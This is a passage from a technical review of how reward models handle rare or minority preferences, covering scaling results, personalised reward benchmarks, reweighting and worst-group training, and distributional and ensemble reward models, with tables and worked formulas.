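Average accuracy rises slowly with scale. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fitted a formula to the accuracy of reward models trained to judge helpfulness:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D is the size of the dataset. If the logarithms are natural, making the model ten times as large adds 1.6 percentage points, and using ten times as much data adds 3.5. Results looked quite different on another set of preferences, so the formula doesn't hold in general.

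Scale may not help at all on matters of taste. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They counted the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. With more data, the models got steadily better at spotting deliberately flawed responses, and the larger ones also improved on questions with checkable answers. Performance on tests of subjective preference showed no clear trend.

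Wang and colleagues suspect that style is part of the reason. Their larger models were more neutral about stylistic features such as length, while some of the subjective tests rewarded particular styles. Net votes also don't record who disagreed, so collecting millions more adds little information about people with unusual tastes.

More hopefully, when they fine-tuned the models on smaller sets of human preferences, the earlier training helped most where data was limited, with gains of over 10% on some tests. Rare preferences also have limited data, so they might benefit in the same way, but the experiment didn't test them separately.

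### A test of personal criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. For each question, the source dataset lists about five criteria that the user wanted an answer to meet. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met the criteria and another that deliberately avoided them.

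Human annotators then rated the responses out of 5. The preferred responses averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for meeting the personal criteria, and the rejected ones averaged 1.4 to 1.5. For accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, the preferred responses averaged 4.9 to 5.0 and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.7. The rejected responses were therefore slightly worse in general too, although Ma and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of response differ only in how well they suit the user.

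The best result in any subject area was 75.94%, by Gemini 3 Flash. When the same model was given the user's actual criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.78% and 99.09%, so the pairs are easy to judge for a model that has the criteria. But Gemini had written the responses from those same criteria, and a user's history might not contain enough information to infer them.

Most models scored well above 50% without any information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between personal criteria and general good sense. For example, one user wanted advice on communicating with a supervisor, which many people would consider part of a good answer anyway. Style might also help a little, since simple classifiers that used only features such as sentence length or function-word frequency reached 61% to 65%. But rewording the responses changed the reward models' accuracy by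 at most 2.1 points, so they probably didn't rely much on surface style.

### Are size and personal accuracy unrelated?

Ma and colleagues see a "stark decoupling" between size and accuracy on personal preferences. The following table combines their three subject areas, weighted by the number of questions, for five families of reward models:

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
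| InternLM2 | 54.9% (1.8B) | 71.4% (7B) | 66.1% (20B) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama) | 67.3% (1B) | 67.3% (3B) | 68.8% (8B) |
| R3 | 66.3% (4B) | 68.1% (8B) | 69.9% (14B) |
| mR3 | 66.1% (4B) | 66.2% (8B) | 64.1% (14B) |
| RM-R1 | 67.6% (7B) | – | 68.1% (14B) |

The 95% confidence intervals are about ±3 points in each subject area and ±1.7 points for the combined figures. Two models' combined figures therefore have to differ by about 2.4 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. By that standard, the clear changes are InternLM2's gain of 16 points and later loss of 5, and R3's gain of nearly 4 from smallest to largest. Ma and colleagues cite mR3's decline from 8B to 14B as evidence for their claim, but it could be due to chance.

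"Stark decoupling" is therefore too strong, especially since the biggest change in the table is an improvement with size. The Skywork models support a weaker claim, that what improves larger models in general barely helps them on personal criteria. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested the models on seven general benchmarks, where the average score rose from 72.3 for the 1B model to 77.1 for the 3B model and 85.8 for the 8B model. On personal criteria, the same increase in size added only about 1.4 points, which is unsurprising because the models received no information about the user.

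Small differences deserve even less weight because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The 8B Skywork model's scores across the three subject areas have a simple average of 68.5% in one table, but another table gives 62.0%. Both tables show InternLM2's rise and fall.

### Adding a user profile

A user's profile consists of ten relevant posts from their history. Ma and colleagues left it out of most tests because standard reward models have only been trained to score a response to a prompt, not to infer from old posts what someone wants now. Adding the raw posts to the prompt lowered accuracy.

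They then trained a separate model, the planner, on about 24,000 other questions with known criteria. The planner reads the user's question and profile and writes a list of likely criteria, which the reward model receives instead of the posts. With this list, the reward model regained the lost accuracy and was often more accurate than without a profile, but it was still much less accurate than with the true criteria.

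The researchers also trained reward models specifically for personalisation, using two sizes of Llama and short descriptions of users based on their past questions. SynthesizeMe uses written personas, and PAL combines several typical preferences. The combined accuracies were:

| Method | 3B, no profile | 8B, no profile | 3B, profile | 8B, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 70.5% | 59.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
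| SynthesizeMe | 69.4% | 60.3% | 67.2% | 59.9% |
| GPO | 64.0% | 64.8% | 66.4% | 65.7% |
| PAL | 58.8% | 50.0% | 52.9% | 55.7% |
| VPL | 55.0% | 64.7% | 56.3% | 66.9% |

With a profile, the larger model did about 7 points worse than the smaller one with two methods, about the same with GPO, and better with PAL and VPL, so a larger model doesn't necessarily use information about the user better. But this is a poor test of how well these methods could work, because the benchmark has only one question per user and the training data came from a different source. The researchers had to adapt methods that normally learn from repeated choices. The best result in the table came from a model without a profile, so none of the methods gained much from the user information.

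### When the prompt reveals the preference

Larger models seem better at recognising a preference that the prompt makes clear. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) had language models write four responses in different styles for each of 1,097 tasks, then write prompts that each suited one response. In a task about defining armed robbery, one prompt comes from someone drafting legal documents and another from someone preparing a talk for teenagers.

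The 24 tested combinations of model and scoring method used models of 7 to 685 billion parameters. An 8B Skywork reward model had the highest pairwise accuracy, 69.97%, compared with 50% for guessing. Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose language model, had the highest accuracy at picking the best of four responses, 49.27%, compared with 25% for guessing.

| Scoring method | Measure | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-235B |
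|---|---|---|---|
| Rank all four responses | Pairwise accuracy | 57.8% | 69.8% |
| Rank all four responses | Best of four | 33.7% | 49.3% |
| Score each response from 1 to 10 | Pairwise accuracy | 45.0% | 58.1% |
| Score each response from 1 to 10 | Best of four | 21.6% | 34.6% |

Part of the gain with individual scores could come from fewer ties, which count as errors. Ranking rules out ties, so its 12-point gain in pairwise accuracy is better evidence that size helped.

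Training and scoring methods mattered about as much. The 8B Skywork model matched Qwen3-235B on both measures. It was also much more consistent, ranking the four responses identically across three wordings of the same prompt 58% of the time, compared with 16% for Qwen3-235B when ranking.

Both benchmarks test whether a model can recognise what someone wants, which it would need to do for rare preferences too. But neither sorts preferences by how common they are, so they don't measure the gap between common and rare ones. *RMGAP* also avoids conflict between preferences, because the prompt shows which response is wanted.

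### Large models as judges of individuals

General-purpose language models can also predict a particular person's choices from examples. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators and gave language models up to eight earlier judgements by the person they had to imitate. Adding these examples raised the models' accuracy by up to 9.9 points. The gains were largest when the examples included the person's explanation of each choice, so explanations from one person may help more than additional labels alone.

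People who diverged from the consensus were harder to imitate, even with this help. This result is close to the missing comparison between support rate and accuracy for real annotators. But the study used prompted judges rather than trained reward models, it had only 21 people per task, and carelessness could again be part of the explanation. The models He and colleagues used date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

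A larger judge could still rely on popularity as a shortcut. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose with size across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 32B, but the bias towards popular options did not shrink. Those questions have correct answers, so the result applies to preferences only by analogy.

No study published by December 2026 appears to vary model size and minority share together. The closest is *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), which reduced the minority's share from 20% to 1% in a task based on film reviews. The average score for how well responses suited the minority fell by 12.3% with MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, and by 5.5% with the paper's own method. These scores measure the trained language model's responses, not the reward model's accuracy, and they don't show whether a larger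 model would lose less.

### More preference pairs

Dong and colleagues varied the amount of training data and found that more of it helped only when a model could represent the disagreement between users:

| Dataset | Reward model | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | Largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Vanilla | 50% | 50% | 49% |
| P-SOUPS | GPO | 49% | 50% | 51% |
| P-SOUPS | Individual | 74% | 79% | 80% |
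| P-SOUPS | Personalised | 55% | 83% | 86% |
| Personal-LLM | Vanilla | 68% | 73% | 74% |
| Personal-LLM | GPO | 72% | 75% | 81% |
| Personal-LLM | Personalised | 74% | 82% | 88% |

(The largest set has 50,000 samples for P-SOUPS and 100,000 for Personal-LLM.)

On P-SOUPS, where users want opposite things, fifty times as much data didn't improve the vanilla model. It didn't improve GPO either, although GPO had each user's past choices. On Personal-LLM, the vanilla model did improve, presumably because users agree on many pairs, but the personalised model's lead over it grew from 6 points to 14.

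These are averages over users. Accuracy for User 8, whose preferences were the least popular, is available at only one training size, so we can't tell whether more data would have helped that user.

A little data from the target user can help more than a lot from other people. For new Personal-LLM users, GPO reached 83% accuracy with 30 of their preference pairs and 85% with 100 or 300. Individual models trained on the full dataset also reached 85%. The vanilla model stayed at 74%, and fine-tuning it on the new user's pairs gave only 71% to 73%. GPO had already learned from other users how to predict preferences from a few choices, so it might adapt more slowly to someone unlike any of them, but the average accuracies don't show whether it does.

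Extra comparisons bring diminishing returns even when everyone has the same preferences. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used one large reward model as the source of all preferences and trained smaller models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. It then measured how much the large model's scores improved when the smaller models selected the responses. The gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would add less than a third as much as going from 600 to 300,000.

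Extra pairs can also fail to help because their quality is too low. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs to their training data, their model did no better on general benchmarks than the one they started with. Adding curated pairs kept improving the scores.

But their curation could hurt accuracy on rare preferences. In the large-scale stage, they kept many pairs because the labels agreed with existing reward models, including one trained on human-verified choices. For one experimental model, they also reversed the labels on discarded pairs and added them back, which raised its average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the discarded labels were probably mistakes. But if a label recorded a genuine rare preference, this procedure could remove it or reverse it to match the common preference, and general benchmark scores wouldn't show that this had happened.

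### Whose data is it?

Doubling a dataset has different effects depending on who supplies the new pairs. *Representation Matters* (2021) models a group's error as a function of both the group's own number of examples, n_g, and the total number, n. Suppose that, for a rare group and a user-conditioned model, the relationship is

error = 4 / √n_g + 5 / √n + 0.05

The first term reflects what the model can learn only from the group's own data, the second reflects what it can learn from everyone's data, and the third is the floor. The dataset starts with 10,000 pairs, 500 of them from the rare group. The table's last column shows what a user-blind model would learn from the same data if everyone contributed contested pairs at the same rate.

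| New data | Pairs from the rare group | Total pairs | Rare group's error (user-conditioned) | Contested pairs (user-blind) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 10,000 | 27.9% | Majority's choice |
| 10,000 pairs from the majority | 500 | 20,000 | 26.4% | Majority's choice |
| 10,000 pairs from everyone | 1,000 | 20,000 | 21.2% | Majority's choice |
| 500 pairs from the rare group | 1,000 | 10,500 | 22.5% | Majority's choice |
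| 10,000 pairs from the rare group | 10,500 | 20,000 | 12.4% | Rare group's choice |

For the user-conditioned model, 500 pairs from the rare group are almost as useful as 10,000 from everyone. The size of this advantage depends on the numbers in the formula, and real groups vary. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) found that a subgroup's share of the training data strongly affected the model's accuracy on that subgroup in some cases and made no difference in others.

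The extra data changes nothing for the user-blind model on contested pairs until the rare group supplies more than half of the labels. The model then switches to that group's choice and becomes wrong for everyone else, who may still be 95% of its users.

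## Does reweighting the data help?

Reweighting makes some people's preference pairs count more in training, usually by multiplying their loss. In a user-blind reward model, it cannot resolve a conflict between groups that disagree about a pair. The model is still right for one group and wrong for the other, or it scores the two responses equally. In a user-conditioned model, reweighting can reduce interference, and minority users gained about three points in the one direct test, but it adds no information about what those users want.

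### What a weight does to a contested pair

Take a pair on which a share π of people choose A and the rest choose B, and give each label for B a weight w. The Bradley–Terry loss becomes

L(m) = −π log σ(m) − w(1 − π) log σ(−m)

and reaches its minimum where

σ(m) = π / (π + w(1 − π)), or m = ln(π / (1 − π)) − ln w

The weight therefore subtracts ln w from the margin. With π = 0.85:

| Weight on minority labels | Predicted chance of A | Margin | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
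|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 1.73 | 100% | 0% |
| 1.3 | 81% | 1.47 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 65% | 0.64 | 100% | 0% |
| 5.67 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 36% | −0.57 | 0% | 100% |

Reward accuracy doesn't change until the weight on the minority's comparisons reaches 5.67 (0.85/0.15). Beyond that, accuracy rises for the minority and falls by the same amount for the majority. Smaller weights can still affect a language model trained on the reward model's scores. If the reference model gives both responses equally often and β = 1, a weight of 1.3 raises the share of B in the policy's responses from 15% to 19%.

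With more than two preferences, reweighting can reduce accuracy for a mid-sized group. In the DSP population of Zhao and colleagues, 60% of users prefer an academic style, 25% prefer a business style, and 5% prefer each of three rare styles. If a user-blind model ranks these styles perfectly and the rare users' labels have weight w, the rare styles overtake business at w = 5 and academic at w = 12.

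| Weight | Accuracy for academic users | Accuracy for business users | Accuracy for rare-style users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 100% | 75% | 25% | 82.5% |
| Between 5 and 12 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 67.5% |
| Above 12 | 25% | 0% | 75% | 26.3% |

Between 5 and 12, the business users bear the whole cost, and the largest group loses nothing.

Weights are easier to justify when the annotators don't represent the users. Importance weighting, a standard statistical technique, weights each label by its group's share of the users divided by its group's share of the training data. If the minority group supplies 15% of the labels but makes up 60% of the users, its labels get a weight of 4 and the others 0.47. The model then ranks B first, which is what most users want.

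### What a weight does when the model knows the user

A user-conditioned model can predict a different margin for each group, so the two groups' labels no longer conflict. With enough data and capacity, the model can minimise each group's loss separately, and multiplying one group's loss by 1.3 or 13 doesn't change where its minimum lies. Weights then matter only if training stops early or the model is too small to fit everyone.

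Reweighting can help in the earlier toy model of interference, where a majority prefers formal answers and a minority prefers casual ones. Without weights, the first training step moves the minority's margin to +0.275, which has the wrong sign. With a weight of w on the minority's labels, the step moves it to 0.425 − 0.15w. A weight of 1.3 gives +0.23, which is still wrong, but a weight of 3 gives −0.025, which is right. The majority's margin is still +0.625, so both groups get the right ranking.

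Giving rare pairs more weight may also offset some of the effects of scarcity, because a short training run might otherwise barely fit them, but it can't replace missing examples.

### A test on simulated users

Zhao and colleagues tested two remedies on top of P-RLHF, the user-conditioned model that learns an embedding for each user. One gave minority pairs a larger weight. The other, regularisation, penalised the model for producing different rewards for different users.

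| Method | Personal-LLM: minority | Personal-LLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF | 70.33% | 89.29% | 69.67% | 78.40% |
| P-RLHF with reweighting | 73.33% | 90.12% | 72.73% | 76.38% |
| P-RLHF with regularisation | 71.33% | 90.06% | 69.13% | 78.98% |

On Personal-LLM, reweighting improved accuracy for both groups, but the minority's gain was nine of its 300 test pairs and could easily be due to chance. On DSP, with 20 test pairs per user, the minority gained 46 correct predictions and the majority lost 172. The majority's loss is too large to attribute to chance, but the minority's gain is borderline statistically. Regularisation did little for the minority in either population.

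Zhao and colleagues' test of reweighting is weak. They tried only weights of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and among the settings that improved fairness, they reported the one with the best majority accuracy. A weight of 1.3 raises the minority's share of the total weight from 15% to only 19%. Giving the minority and majority equal shares would require a weight of 5.67.

They did test something close to the opposite extreme, by continuing to train P-RLHF on minority data alone. Minority accuracy rose to 86.67% on Personal-LLM and 82.73% on DSP, while majority accuracy fell to 74.47% and 49.41%. The minority data evidently contained enough information for well over 70% accuracy, so scarcity can't fully explain the original figures. But some of the gain on DSP may not require knowledge of individual users, because a model that simply ranked the three rare styles above the common ones would get 75% for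 the minority. Nobody seems to have tested the range between these extremes, which might include a useful compromise.

### Training for the worst-served group

Instead of fixing the weights in advance, a worst-group objective adjusts them during training. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply this idea to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their method, Group Robust Preference Optimization, minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

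1. Add each person's group to the prompt, for example as a country name, and give every group a starting weight.
2. Draw a group at random, in proportion to its share of the data, and then draw one of its preference pairs.
3. Calculate the loss on that pair, and divide it by the group's share of the data so that small groups aren't at a disadvantage for being drawn less often.
4. Multiply the group's weight by e^(step size × adjusted loss), then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
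5. Update the language model on that pair, multiplying the update by the group's new weight and again dividing by its share of the data.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have average losses of 0.3 and 0.9. With a step size of 0.1, the second group's weight typically grows to about 65% after ten steps. It keeps growing as long as that group has the higher loss.

Adding the group to the prompt is essential because the model would otherwise have to give both groups the same margin on a contested pair. A margin of zero would then minimize the higher of the two groups' losses, whatever the groups' sizes. Accuracy would be 50% for both groups, so overall accuracy on a pair with an 85–15 split would fall from 85% to 50%.

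In simulations with 300 preference pairs and two groups, the method had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary DPO. It also beat fixed weights based on group size. Those weights help when the groups differ in size, but have no effect when the groups are equally large and one is harder to learn.

Ramesh and colleagues then trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on opinion survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, the preferred response was the country's most popular answer and the rejected one was another option chosen at random. Over five runs, a version of the method with a squared loss improved accuracy for the country where the model did worst and narrowed the gap between the countries with the highest and lowest loss.

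The two worst-served groups were the second and fifth. If the numbering follows the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data. The experiment is therefore about demographic groups that are hard to predict rather than rare preferences. It may even work against rare preferences within a country, because only the most popular answer counts as preferred.

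A high loss can also come from noise. A group whose members choose at random can't have a loss below 0.69 on new pairs, so its weight could keep growing even though the model has nothing to learn from it. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and offer a version that balances average performance with performance on the worst-performing group.

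The method requires knowing each person's group, both in training and in use. People with rare preferences may not know that their preferences are rare, and demographic labels may not identify them. In *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025) propose finding the groups automatically. They train two models, assign each user to the one that better predicts that user's conversations, retrain each model on its assigned users, and repeat.

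### Do the weights keep their effect?

Reweighting can lose its effect if training goes on long enough. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with weights of up to 256 to 1 in favour of one class. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the networks classified as dogs, but after enough passes through the data, they had no clear effect.

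A large network can eventually classify every training example correctly. After that, it reduces the loss mainly by increasing its margins, and the examples nearest the boundary between the classes determine where that boundary settles. Reweighting changes how much each example contributes to the loss but not its position, so it should have little effect on the final boundary. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of this, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports consistent results from a replication.

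A user-blind reward model can't fit two opposite labels on an identical pair, so the weight formula above would still apply to such pairs. But most real pairs have only one label, and a large network could memorise all of those labels. Byrd and Lipton tested a similar case by reversing 5% of the labels in each class. The weights still had little effect once the network had fitted the training data.

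Reward models usually train too briefly for this to happen. Zhao and colleagues made one pass through the DSP data and two through Personal-LLM. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model that normally needs three or four passes, the effect of the most extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle.

Reweighting the data can also change a large reward model substantially. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimated how each preference pair affected the performance of a 9-billion-parameter reward model, then reweighted the pairs to make the model rely less on style. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on a test in which the worse answer has the more appealing style, and overall accuracy on the benchmark did not fall. The same weights also worked for models with 2 and 27 billion parameters. However, the experiment concerns style bias, where one answer is correct,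 so it does not show that reweighting helps with rare preferences.

Training length matters more in research on worst-group accuracy, where models often make many passes. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared several methods on four image and text classification tasks. The table shows average worst-group accuracy, and how much it fell when they ruled out early stopping and strong regularisation:

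| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Fall without early stopping or strong regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 9.4 points |
| Reweighting to balance the groups | 78.4% | 12 points |
| Discarding data to balance the groups | 78.8% | 1.5 points |
| Worst-group objective | 80.5% | 10.3 points |

The worst-group objective's lead over reweighting comes entirely from one task. On the other three, both average 81.3%. Discarding data is more robust than reweighting because it removes examples instead of making them count less, but it could greatly shrink a reward model's training set. Balancing the five DSP styles this way would leave only a quarter of the data.

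Idrissi and colleagues also found that group labels matter most for choosing between trained models. When they chose by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the reweighted models' worst-group accuracy fell by 17 points. A developer who compares reweighted reward models only by overall accuracy could therefore discard the one that is most accurate for the minority.

Every example in these tasks has a correct label, so the results may carry over to reward models that receive information about the user but use popularity as a shortcut. They would not carry over to conflicts between users' preferences in reward models that don't receive that information.

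### Fairness between what?

Several newer objectives also aim at fairness, but most of them equalise something other than accuracy for common and rare preferences.

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, treat reward as a resource to share out among preference pairs. They add a term to the training objective that favours similar margins across the data. One measure they consider is Jain's index, which for margins a₁ to aₙ is

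J = (Σa)² / (n Σa²)

Two margins of 2 and 2 give an index of 1, while margins of 3 and 1 give 0.8. A standard reward model gave noticeably different rewards to helpfulness and harmlessness data, and the paper's versions reduced the difference. The paper applies the idea to both reward models and policies, but its groups are kinds of data, such as long and short responses, rather than people with rare preferences.

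Jain's index wouldn't help when users disagree about the same pair. Suppose 85 labels favor A and 15 favor B. A model that doesn't know which user gave each label has a margin of m on the 85 labels and −m on the 15. The index is (0.85 − 0.15)² = 0.49 for any nonzero m, so it provides no reason to change the ranking.

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of the same name for training reward models to limit differences between demographic groups. One version requires the model to give people's actual choices a similar average probability in every group. Training adds a penalty whenever the difference between groups exceeds a set tolerance, and increases the penalty for as long as the violation lasts. Equal averages don't guarantee that the worse-served group benefits, because lowering the other group's average also satisfies the requirement.

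Choi and colleagues trained three small models on PRISM and tested them on BBQ, a benchmark for social stereotypes. On questions without enough information to answer, this version cut Gemma-2-2b's bias score from 14.73 to 6.81, while accuracy fell slightly from 63.91% to 63.20%. The baseline is the original language model, so some of the improvement might come from any training on PRISM. A lower stereotype score also doesn't mean that the reward model predicts minority users' choices better.

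*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that addresses rare preferences more directly, but the method trains the policy rather than the reward model. The method modifies Group Relative Policy Optimization, which generates a group of responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The personalized version instead compares each response's score with the average past score for users with similar preferences. If a minority's responses usually score 0.3 and a majority's 0.8, a score of 0.5 counts as a success for a minority user and a failure for a majority user.

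They tested this on predicting which film a person would watch next, with users clustered by their profiles:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Group Relative Policy Optimization | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
| VPL | 75.3% | 23.2 points |

Average accuracy rose by nearly four points, but the gap hardly narrowed. Assigning users to clusters at random removed the benefit. The film task has a known correct answer. If the method relied on a learned reward model instead, any errors in that model's scores for people with rare preferences would carry over.

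A weighting scheme can even be designed to reduce the influence of rare preferences. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) gives a cultural minority's pairs less weight the more strongly a model of global preferences favours the rejected response, because a label that contradicts a strong consensus is more likely to be a mistake. That may be true on average, but the scheme also reduces the weight of the genuine minority preferences that differ most from the global ones.

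### Weights or more labels?

Weighting a minority's pairs makes the overall estimate less precise, because the result depends more heavily on fewer labels. The effective sample size measures this loss:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

With 850 majority pairs at weight 1 and 150 minority pairs at weight 5.67, the weights add up to 1,700 and their squares to about 5,667. The effective sample size is 1,700² / 5,667 = 510, so an average over the 1,000 weighted pairs is about as precise as one over 510 equally weighted pairs. Its standard error is 40% larger than it would be without weights.

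| Data | Minority's share of total weight | Effective sample size, everyone | Effective sample size, minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 majority and 150 minority pairs | 15% | 1,000 | 150 |
| The same, with a weight of 1.3 | 19% | 990 | 150 |
| The same, with a weight of 5.67 | 50% | 510 | 150 |
| 150 pairs from each group | 50% | 300 | 150 |
| 850 pairs from each group | 50% | 1,700 | 850 |

Reweighting never changes the last column, because the minority group still has only 150 labels. It also increases the influence of mistakes. If 15 of the 150 labels are wrong, a weight of 5.67 makes them count as much as 85. Collecting 700 more minority pairs balances the groups equally well and, if error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, also cuts the error in what the model learns from the minority's own data by a factor of about 2.4.

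Choi and colleagues' theory leads to a similar conclusion. More computation can reduce two of the three terms in their bound on the remaining unfairness, but the third shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples in the smallest group.

New labels cost money, and annotators who hold the minority preference may be hard to find. If each person labels 20 pairs, 700 pairs require 35 of these annotators. To find them by recruiting at random, a developer would have to screen about 230 people if the minority is 15% of the population, and about 700 people if it is 5%. Screening would have to rely on people's choices over several contested pairs.

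## Can a reward model represent disagreement without knowing who is asking?

A reward model that doesn't know who is asking can still represent disagreement if it gives each response more than a single score. It can then predict, for example, that 15% of people will prefer response B to response A, but not whether the current user is one of them. Developers can use such predictions to avoid responses that some people hate, to offer several different responses, or to train one language model that serves no group very badly. Rare preferences benefit less reliably than common ones because each of these methods can overlook a small group.

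### A distribution instead of a score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning to address hidden context. The method replaces each response's score with a distribution of possible utilities. The spread represents differences between people or standards rather than a shortage of data, so it should remain no matter how many labels the developer collects.

The mean-and-variance version gives each response an average utility μ and a standard deviation s. It treats the utilities of two responses as independent draws from normal distributions, so

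P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability of the person's actual choice. Suppose A's average utility is 1 and B's is 0. If both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of people choose A. If A's standard deviation is 2, it predicts only 69%, although A's lead is the same.

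The categorical version assigns each response a probability for each of a fixed set of evenly spaced utility levels. The chance that someone prefers response A to response B is the probability that A's level is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. Unlike a normal curve, this distribution can have two peaks, such as one for the 85% who like a response and another for the 15% who hate it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on the Anthropic data that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels. They measured how much of the variation in utility the response itself explains:

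r² = variance of the averages / (variance of the averages + average variance within a response)

| Training labels | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture, since r² fell when the labels followed two standards. But for helpfulness labels alone, one version attributes 11% of the variation to hidden context and the other 37%. The measure therefore seems better suited to comparing datasets than to estimating how much people disagree.

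Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained distributional reward models, using every annotator's label. Standard models did no better than chance at telling contested pairs from agreed ones. The distributional models' AUROC was 0.16 higher, so they probably still missed many contested pairs.

### What a wide distribution leaves out

Suppose 85% of people like formal answers and dislike casual ones, and the other 15% have the opposite preferences. A categorical model could give the formal answer an 85% chance of utility 1 and a 15% chance of utility 0, with the opposite for the casual answer. It would then correctly predict that 85% of people prefer the formal answer (72.25% plus half of the 25.5% chance of a tie). But the same distributions imply that about 13% of people like both answers and another 13% like neither, although this population has no such people.

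The model doesn't record that the same people like the casual answer and dislike the formal one. It also gives every user the same two distributions, so ranking by average utility still puts the formal answer first for everyone. Noise can widen a distribution too, so a wide one may not indicate a consistent preference.

Developers can instead rank responses by a low percentile of the distribution, which penalises responses that some people would strongly dislike. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the first percentile and repeated their test on jailbreak prompts:

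| Model trained on both kinds of label | Prefers the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious ranking. The distributions alone didn't help, since both versions did worse than the standard model on jailbreaks when they ranked by average.

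That ranking protects rare dislikes but not rare likes. In the earlier example from Shirali and colleagues, 10% of people find a response offensive. The response's first percentile is −10, against 0.5 for the alternative, so the alternative ranks higher and the minority is spared something it hates. If instead 10% love a response (10) and the rest find it dull (0), its first percentile is 0, so the alternative still ranks higher and the minority misses out. In the mean-and-variance version, the first percentile is μ − 2.33s, which penalises a wide distribution even if it is wide only because a few people love the response.

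### A set of reward functions that matches the vote

An ensemble of complete reward functions can preserve the links between preferences that separate distributions lose. Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), propose that the members should disagree as often as people do. If 30% of annotators prefer B to A, members with 30% of the total weight should score B higher. The calibration error is the average of

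(share of the ensemble that prefers A − share of annotators who prefer A)²

over all pairs. Calculating it requires several labels per pair but no annotator identifiers.

A small ensemble can be fairly well calibrated however many annotators there are. If we pick k annotators at random and use their true reward functions as equally weighted members, the expected squared error on a pair is p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of the population that prefers A. This is never more than 1/(4k). Some ensemble of k members must do at least as well as the average, so its error is also at most 1/(4k). For five members, that bound is 0.05, or a typical discrepancy of 22 percentage points. For 25 members, it is 0.01, or 10 points.

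A discrepancy of that size can completely hide a rare preference. Suppose 10% of people consistently prefer casual answers and the ensemble has five equally weighted members. Each member counts for 20%, so the rare preference has only enough support for half a member.

| Ensemble of five | Share preferring the casual answer on contested pairs | Calibration error on contested pairs |
|---|---|---|
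| No member prefers casual answers | 0% | 0.01 |
| One member always prefers them | 20% | 0.01 |
| One member prefers them on half of the pairs | 20% on half, 0% on half | 0.01 |

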